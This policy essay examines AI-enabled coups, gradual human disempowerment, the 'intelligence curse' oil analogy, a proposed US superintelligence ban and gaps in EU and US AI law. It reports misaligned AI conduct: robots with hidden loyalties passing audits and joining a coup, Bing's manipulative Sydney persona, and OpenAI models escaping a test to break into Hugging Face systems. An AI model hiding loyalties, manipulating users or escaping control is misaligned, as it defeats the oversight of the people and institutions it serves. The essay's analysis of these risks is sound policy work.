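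The main proposed defence against hidden loyalties is an audit, in which outside specialists would test a system before a government relied on it. Passing the tests would not prove that the system had no hidden loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the danger of a military robot that passes its security tests and still takes part in a coup. Auditors would also need to know how the developer had built the system and who could change it, and they should not depend on the developer for their next contract.

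Governments need oversight too. The US defence act for 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI, including how to keep humans involved in decisions and prevent misuse. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no staff or budget of its own and may have met only a few times by then, so the report's value may depend on whether members of Congress press for more.

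OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave, which includes refusing to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons, much as Davidson and colleagues do, that illegitimate takeovers have needed the cooperation of many people and that AI could remove that need. It wants Claude to consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether the resulting power is still subject to checks, when judging legitimacy.

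These promises make it easier for employees and journalists to notice when a company breaks them. But the company can rewrite them, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, which leaves out some models trained for specialised purposes. The people most able to misuse an AI company's systems often also decide whether it keeps its promises. Outside auditors, protected whistleblowers and contract terms that customers could enforce in court would make the promises more credible.

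### How likely is such a coup?

Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, which may be the best reason to think a coup of this kind is not close. A government has to buy and maintain many machines before it can do without soldiers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

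Davidson and colleagues accept that armies will be cautious but expect competition to push them into adopting AI too quickly. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 supports this prediction. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An order to hurry does not guarantee fast adoption, but a plotter would need to replace or do without only the people whose refusal could stop him, such as the troops around a parliament, rather than a whole army.

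Competition between AI companies weakens the argument about exclusive access. As long as several companies have models of similar quality, and open models trail them by only months, a plotter's opponents can use AI nearly as good as his. Competition offers less protection against loyal machines, since a president could buy robots from three rival companies and require all of them to obey him. It can also make one company's refusal ineffective, because a government can turn to a rival.

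Established democracies, where successful coups are very rare, have other defences. Whoever seizes the capital still has to deal with courts, regional governments, broadcasters and banks. In Seoul, the lawmakers' vote mattered because it gave soldiers and officials a clear legal reason to stop. But judges and legislators depend on other people to carry out their decisions. If AI systems that obeyed only the president had controlled the building, the vote might have achieved nothing.

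The argument also depends on four uncertain assumptions: AI would have to surpass human experts in several fields, governments or companies would have to give it real power, the plotters would have to keep control of it, and their opponents would have to fail to stop them. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Nobody has the data to estimate the true probability well, but it could be higher, because AI that surpassed human experts would also be more tempting to deploy and harder to oppose.

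AI has begun to show some of the abilities a small group would need to seize or keep political power. In written conversations, it is already more persuasive than elite debaters, but persuading a country to accept a coup would be much harder.

The uncertainty matters less for safeguards that are useful anyway. Tamper-proof records of who gave orders to a military system, for example, would also help investigate accidents and corruption. Sharing dangerous capabilities widely could itself do harm, so it should require stronger evidence. Governments would have to adopt most of these safeguards before AI replaced many soldiers and officials, because a ruler who already had obedient machines would have little reason to accept limits on them.

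## Could people lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power?

Government offices and companies might replace people with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost. The government could then stop needing people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, even if nobody planned a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could leave people permanently unable to influence the institutions they live under, even if no AI system rebelled and AI improved only gradually.

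They think institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people to do the work, buy the products, pay the taxes and obey the rules, so an institution that badly neglects people eventually harms itself. This second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The researchers claim only that this need for people has limited how badly institutions can behave, not that existing institutions are just.

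### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Coffee drinkers have wages to spend, so companies sell coffee that people like. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI might compete with people at nearly every mental task, including those that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

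A company with doubts about replacing workers with software could find it hard to hold back. If its managers check every purchase while a rival's software buys instantly, the rival may take its customers. Employers must also pay workers at least the minimum wage, and often pay social contributions for them, but owe nothing similar for software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs if an employer wants to hire people again.

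Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before, thanks to shares or government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. The second outcome is much more speculative, since governments would have to let it happen. But rising wages would not rule it out. In the researchers' simplified model, wages rise as AI starts taking over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

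### Culture

Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a destructive idea could keep spreading even if few people believed it.

A small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

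AI companions can also offer people more patience and affection than their friends have time to give. It is hard to say what someone who prefers such a companion has lost, especially since culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture made largely by AI would not obviously be bad, but they worry that people would be less able to change it if it became harmful.

### The state

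Governments need people to pay taxes and enforce orders. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push states towards more inclusive institutions. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education and the rule of law, which contributed to democracy about two generations later. Governments that got their revenue from taxes on AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to invest in these things.

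AI could also make government harder to correct. A benefits office might use software to replace each caseworker who retires. Ten years later, nobody there would know how to assess a claim. Councillors could still legally vote to switch the software off, but they would have no practical way to do it, because claimants would receive no money the following week. This could happen even though no single retirement seemed important at the time.

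### How the problem could spread

Governments regulate markets and voters choose governments, so these systems may correct one another, but harm can also spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more of them.

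Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government uses taxes on AI companies to pay everybody an income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on them for taxes. If the government also censors harmful AI-generated content, it gains power over public debate.

This is a real danger, though its size is uncertain. Public pensions and state schools also made people more dependent on governments, and many countries that introduced them remained democracies, but those governments still needed workers.

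### Is AI like oil?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource instead of from taxing their citizens. Drago and Laine think powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the institutions' hold on power. If AI brought in the money instead, the first reason would disappear.

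An invented example shows how this might affect a government's budget. Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year:

| Source of revenue | Before AI replaces most workers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | €60 billion | €15 billion |
| Taxes on spending | €25 billion | €20 billion |
| Taxes on companies | €15 billion | €85 billion |
| Total | €100 billion | €120 billion |

At first, a training scheme that costs the government €1 billion raises wages by €4 billion, and the government gets €1.2 billion back through its 30 per cent tax on wages. Later the same scheme raises wages by only €1 billion and brings in €0.3 billion. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government €5 billion in wage taxes, but would now cost it €1.25 billion. Everyone still has a vote and the government has more money than before, but it gains less from training its citizens and has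 less to fear if they refuse to work.

Real tax systems are exposed to such a change because advanced economies rely heavily on taxing income from work, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They suggest that governments could turn to consumption taxes as AI displaces workers. If autonomous AI systems later produced most of the value and used a growing share of resources, governments might have to tax the systems themselves. Consumption taxes might not preserve citizens' influence if people live on government payments, because taxing their spending only returns some of the government's own money.

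### What happened in countries with oil

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it did. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

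If they are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that taxes them heavily could come to resemble an oil state. If the companies keep them, the government may stay short of money and dependent on its citizens, but the companies become more powerful.

Existing institutions matter too. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Oil now provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person.

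Dictatorships with similar resources can also treat people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and both later had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers with oil build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt.

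Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in some ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. AI surveillance and armed drones might also remove the threat of revolt that helps explain Oman's welfare state.

The comparison with oil states is too pessimistic in other ways. Several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are already democracies, as Norway was when it found oil. An oil state can sell to foreigners, whereas many AI companies sell to businesses whose customers need incomes. Drago and Laine think, however, that companies could eventually trade mostly with one another. Competition could also keep AI companies' profits too small for a government to fund itself by taxing them.

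### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill in the US Congress that comes closest to addressing this worry is one that Sanders and Casar announced in early September 2026, publishing its text on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying such a system.

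Sanders and Casar, the sponsors, used a broader definition in their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covered systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and it gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example of disempowering humanity. With either wording, a court might have to decide which tasks count, and whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

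According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to modify their own functions, deceive people, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Work on other advanced AI would stop at once. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or about 12 days of computing on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, a requirement that could favour those large enough to get one. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

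Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on an international ban.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). President Trump told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously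 but called for "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a ban would leave out

The bill deals with a machine that could overpower people, but gradual disempowerment may involve no such machine. The software that replaced the benefits office's caseworkers could not plan to disempower anyone, and it would probably fall outside both definitions of superintelligence. The same is true of a model that drafts laws or recommends news.

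The pause might still help. If the most capable models stopped improving for several years, companies would find it harder to replace people in the most demanding jobs, and governments would have more time to adapt. But companies could keep replacing people with the models they already had. The new department could perhaps use its approval process to ask how a system would affect jobs or public offices, but the duties listed in the sponsors' summary concern dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out cyberattacks.

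A commenter on *the intelligence curse an essay series*, the version of Drago and Laine's work on the forum LessWrong, made the opposite objection. The commenter argued that AI that could run an entire economy would already be dangerous enough to escape control, so job losses are the lesser worry. If so, Sanders and Casar have their priorities right. But people could lose a good deal of influence long before AI could run everything.

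In a separate bill, Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund to address the economic side. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he wants the public to share in the wealth that AI creates, as Norwegians and Alaskans share in wealth from oil. The government would finance the fund with a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund could protect people's incomes if wages fell. It could also make them dependent on the government that manages it, so the rules about who controls the fund would matter as much as its size.

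Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures that would still be needed if superintelligence were banned. Governments could require that humans make critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such rules to work only temporarily, because companies and countries that ignored them could gain an advantage. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

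### Could people change course?

The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that governments neglect people who produce little. Most pensioners no longer work, and many pay little tax, yet politicians in democracies take great care not to offend them because they vote. A population that lived on income from AI might be just as hard to ignore, although it would lack some of pensioners' advantages. Pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers expect to retire one day.

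Shareholders could also tell a company to keep human managers, though competition would make this expensive. Owning a lot may not be enough to keep control, either. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs were also people, this example shows how power can move from one group to another, not that humanity can lose it altogether.

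Automation has sometimes helped extend the vote. In the early nineteenth century, threshing machines took winter work from English farm labourers, and in 1830 many of them began smashing the machines. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more unrest where the machines had spread. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that voters near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament gave more people the vote the following year.

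The labourers gained little, because the reform mostly benefited middle-class men and most farm workers could not vote until after 1884. Their riots worked partly because the government could not be sure of containing them, and a government with AI-powered police might feel more secure.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out this kind of conflict. He argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it down, such as people forming opinions about a technology, organising against it and electing politicians who promise to restrict it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

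The Sanders and Casar bill fits this criticism well, as do the voters of Festus, Missouri, who removed council members after a dispute over a data centre. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice the problem and resist, but argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy. Neither side can show in advance whether resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. Conflict could also speed up the process. Chinese police, for example, bought more face recognition technology after unrest. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but does not rule out one with riots and reversals.

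### Can anyone measure it?

The theory of gradual disempowerment is hard to test because, in the early stages, people might have higher incomes, less crime and quicker public services even as their influence declined. If the theory is compatible with both prosperity and poverty, neither is good evidence for it.

Drago and Laine find a more definite sign in the sources of government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They think the intelligence curse will have taken hold when governments' revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so this sign would show only that a country was exposed to the danger, not that its people had lost control.

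Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of the economy that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. Some of these would be hard to interpret, because tax laws were complicated long before AI, and a manager who approves every AI recommendation might still count as a human decision-maker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a chain of events, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic necessities. A regulator could watch for each step, but the chain is a scenario and does not measure how far any country has moved along it.

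One of the first large attempts to measure disempowerment looked at individuals. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when someone let the chatbot decide what to say to a partner. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do so, but such conversations became more common over time, and users tended to rate them more favourably than others.

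This is useful evidence that people may willingly hand over some of their judgement, but it does not show that companies or governments have become less responsive to them. Researchers could test this by checking whether governments that rely more on AI respond less to changes in public opinion. A benefits office could run a simpler test by switching off its software for a day each year to see whether its staff can still assess claims.

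## How far do current AI laws protect democratic institutions and limit concentrated power?

None of the main AI laws requires a benefits office to test whether its staff could manage without their software. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires that a person be able to override or stop high-risk systems (AI used for sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets benefits). But an official who can stop the software may still not know how to assess a claim without it.

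### Where the AI Act mentions democracy

Under Article 1 of the AI Act, the law's aims include a high level of protection for "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including democracy, the rule of law" and the environment (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The wording is odd because the Charter, the EU's list of fundamental rights, mentions democracy as a principle in its preamble but grants more specific rights, such as the right to vote in European elections.

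Democracy appears much less often in the articles that impose duties. Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission must consider the same three when deciding whether to add a new use of AI to the high-risk list.

The list itself, Annex III, does cover democracy in its last entry, point 8. This entry includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI meant to influence the result of an election or referendum or the way people vote. Legislators included these systems because they could seriously affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

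High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must test the system, manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, an official summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those in point 8, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, so campaigns in that election will not have to follow the high-risk rules.

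A system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. For these older systems, public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and thinks it only gives the EU more time. Raposo objects that the high-risk rules demand too much, but someone who wants stronger protection for elections could also agree that a delay solves nothing.

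### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act's widest duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risk". This is risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose for their proposed pause.

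The phrase "society as a whole" lets the Commission act on a societal harm even if nobody can identify a victim. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

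Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation is the most relevant to politics. It means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, which the Code says could undermine democratic processes.

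The Code mentions concentration of power only as an example of other risks that might arise beyond the four. A company must consider whether such risks apply to its model, but it makes the first judgement itself, and few companies are likely to report that they have too much power.

### The Council of Europe convention

Article 5 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention requires governments to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. It also requires measures to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

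"Seek to ensure" is weak wording because a government can try, fail and still comply. Governments may also either apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with companies in some other way, and they need not apply them to national security. The convention requires remedies for violations of human rights but not for damage to democracy. It creates no court, and instead representatives of the member governments meet to discuss how well it is working.

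The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework* describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. For Europeans, the convention would add little to the AI Act apart from the broader wording of the convention's Article 5.

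### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

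New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law, including the lower threshold of 50 people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

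A rigged election could fall outside both laws because it need not kill anyone or destroy property. Even a violent coup might not be covered, because if military robots killed 60 protesters on a general's orders, a human would have been supervising the crime.

California may widen its law to cover more AI incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that an executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of the incidents developers must report. At present, developers must report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. The institute wants them to report thefts, cyberattacks by models and escapes from control whether or not they cause harm, but its list doesn't include using a model to gain political power.

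### Four test cases

These laws look different when applied to particular situations:

| Case | Closest rules | Who enforces them | Who may complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits agency depends on one AI supplier | Procurement law, and the AI Act's rules on benefits software | Courts and national AI regulators | Rival bidders about the contract; anyone about a breach of the AI Act |
| A chatbot's owner slants its answers before an election | The AI Act's rules on elections and systemic risk, and the EU's Digital Services Act | Mainly the European Commission | Anyone, if the chatbot breaks a rule |
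| A developer's leaders use an unreleased model for politics | Campaign finance law, with limited help from SB 53 | The US Federal Election Commission; California's attorney general | Anyone, to the Federal Election Commission |
| A court uses AI to draft judgments | The AI Act's rules on courts | Usually the national data protection authority | Anyone; the losing party can also appeal |

### An agency with one supplier

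From December 2027, software that decides who is eligible for public benefits will have to meet the Act's high-risk rules. An agency using it will have to monitor it, tell claimants about it and assess its effects on their rights. The agency could do all this and still be unable to leave its supplier. A resident could complain that the agency had skipped the assessment, but no rule in the Act forbids the agency from depending on its supplier.

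Procurement law is more relevant, because an agency must normally invite bids for a large contract. A losing bidder can challenge the result in court, though a resident usually can't. But if only one company can do the work for technical reasons, the agency may negotiate with that company alone, which can make dependence worse. The agency can't use this exception if it ruled out other companies by writing artificially narrow requirements, but after ten years with one supplier, it may have no real alternative.

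The EU's Data Act, in force since 2024, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and applications to a rival. This makes switching easier, but it does not restore the expertise a public agency loses when its caseworkers retire.

### A chatbot that takes sides

The rules on elections depend on what a system is for. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that a system can be high-risk if its provider intends it to change whom people vote for or whether they vote, even if it never does. This would cover a party's chatbot that argues for its candidate and software that aims political advertisements at particular voters. It would not cover software that drafts slogans for party staff to review, because voters don't deal with it directly.

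The Act is harder to apply to the owner of a popular chatbot who secretly slants its answers, because it defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. An owner who wanted to swing an election in secret would not state that purpose there. The Commission also excludes ordinary recommendation systems that happen to influence political opinions, such as one that ranks videos of all kinds.

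The draft guidelines might still cover some general chatbots. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, interprets them as treating a chatbot like a voting-advice tool if it has no safeguard against giving such advice. EPD welcomes this but wants the Commission to state it more clearly in the final version, due by the end of 2026.

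Such a safeguard would not prevent a hidden slant. A chatbot could refuse to recommend a party and still describe one party's tax plans as sensible and the other's as reckless. The Code's rule on harmful manipulation is better suited to this problem because it does not depend on what the owner has announced. It still relies on the owner to test its own model, although the Commission can request documents and run its own evaluation.

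The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections. It therefore covers a chatbot built into X, such as Grok, but may not cover a chatbot on its own website. In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not address these risks, and courts might well protect a company's choice of how its chatbot answers political questions as free speech.

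Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive power under the AI Act over chatbots made by the same company as their underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors. This is better than leaving a small country's regulator to face a global company alone.

### An unreleased model

Suppose the head of an American AI company uses an unreleased model to plan how to defeat legislators who want to regulate the company. The model might identify the weakest candidates, predict which arguments would hurt them and draft thousands of messages.

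The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Using a model in a political campaign is none of these, so that exclusion should not protect the company. But the duties on systemic risk are written for models on the EU market, and LawAI says it is uncertain how far they cover models that a company uses only internally. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for Europe must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait. Even under that argument, a company could avoid the duties by never planning to sell the model there.

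The answer might change if the company used the model to run a chatbot that talked to European voters. The Act can apply to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and the chatbot's purpose would be to influence votes. If only the company's staff read the model's advice, voters would not be directly exposed to it, so the Act's election rules would not apply.

California requires large developers to send its emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, and SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A plan to win seats in Congress would be neither, so an employee who disclosed it could not rely on that protection.

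American campaign finance law fits better. A company may not give money or free services to a candidate for federal office, and the use of a powerful model would presumably count as a service. But it may spend as much as it likes on its own campaign if it does not coordinate with the candidate. Anyone may complain to the Federal Election Commission about a breach, but few people would know that one had happened.

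### A court that drafts with AI

The AI Act covers courts best. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a case, finds the relevant law and drafts a judgment. Such a system is high-risk even if a judge reads every word of the draft, and so is software that drafts decisions in small claims. Courts may still use these systems, but under recital 61, AI should only support judges, not replace them, and a human must make the final decision.

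The Act requires the people overseeing a system to understand its limits and know about the temptation to trust it too much, but it does not set a minimum time for reading a draft. A busy court could therefore comply on paper while its judges approved every draft without reading it and gradually stopped deciding cases.

The Commission does not count court software as high-risk if it only transcribes hearings or removes names from judgments. It also excludes software that assigns cases to judges by their specialism, workload and holidays, which it regards as administration. Assigning a single case is administrative, but a government that could influence which judge heard its opponents' cases would have considerable power over the courts. In Poland, where the justice ministry's software assigns judges, campaigners had to sue to find out how it works.

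The losing party in a case has better remedies here than in the other three. She can appeal, and the Act gives her a right to an explanation of the AI's role if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects her. The regulator's powers are rightly limited, because it must not interfere with judges when they decide cases.

### Why the aims are broader than the duties

Legislators can agree that democracy matters without agreeing on what would damage it. They put the agreement into Article 1 and the recitals, which impose no specific duties. A duty backed by a fine has to be precise enough for a company to tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. A ban on weakening democracy would be too vague for this, unlike a ban on selling a system without testing it.

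The AI Act also works like a product safety law, as the Commission says in its draft guidelines. Such laws deal well with products that fail, but a political danger may come from a product that works exactly as its owner wants, as face recognition did in the town whose residents stopped marching. The guidelines leave illegitimate interference in elections to other EU laws and say that the high-risk rules are meant for systems in legitimate use.

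Remedies are narrower still, with one important exception. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to a regulator. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a legal commentary, notes that the complainant does not seem to need a personal interest or proof of damage. A resident could therefore complain about a camera they have never been near. This is close to what Smuha wanted in 2021.

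But the right to complain guarantees little. The text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* requires regulators to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures, but does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Only people affected by a decision have the right to an explanation. Consumer organisations can sue companies that break the Act and harm consumers collectively, but this does not cover citizens' concerns about their government, because they are not acting as consumers.

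Some people may not know where to complain. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those contact points were provisional. Some countries missing from the list, such as Germany, already had a regulator preparing for the work.

### Can broad aims fill the gaps?

A defender of the Act can reply that the aims in Article 1 are useful where the detailed rules don't settle a question, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording. LawAI gives an example in which this approach has already made a difference.

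The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by four kinds of harm: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident. None of the four harms clearly applied, because lawyers seem to understand "property" here as physical objects, but the Commission had already said in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, since regulators need to know about them.

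Lawyers could use the same method to protect democracy. If Article 1 treats democracy as part of fundamental rights, a developer's assessment of risks to those rights should include elections. EPD's analysis also suggests that interpretation can help, because the Commission's draft covers far more election systems than EPD had expected.

Interpreting the Act by its purpose cannot cover every case. Annex III is a closed list, so a judge may not add another political use of AI just because it seems dangerous. The Commission can add uses, but only within the eight areas the Act already names and through a formal procedure that Parliament and the Council may block. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. A company facing a large fine would argue, with some justification, that it could not have found the rule in the text. Broad aims therefore help most when an existing duty is vague,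 as with systemic risk, and least when there is no duty at all, as with the agency and its supplier.

### Doubts about democratic oversight

Scott Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that neither law nor government, democratic or authoritarian, can hold advanced AI to account, however the laws are worded. Courts classify behaviour as legal or illegal, but Veitch thinks the behaviour of autonomous AI fits neither category, because the AI is not a legal person, forms no intentions that a court would recognise and does not fear punishment. He calls this "a-legality".

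Veitch's argument does not establish his conclusion, because the law can hold people responsible for things that are not legal persons and do not fear fines. For example, it can make a dog's owner pay for a bite. The AI Act similarly places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. The argument is more convincing for software that runs on many computers at once and that no identifiable person controls, which Veitch also discusses.

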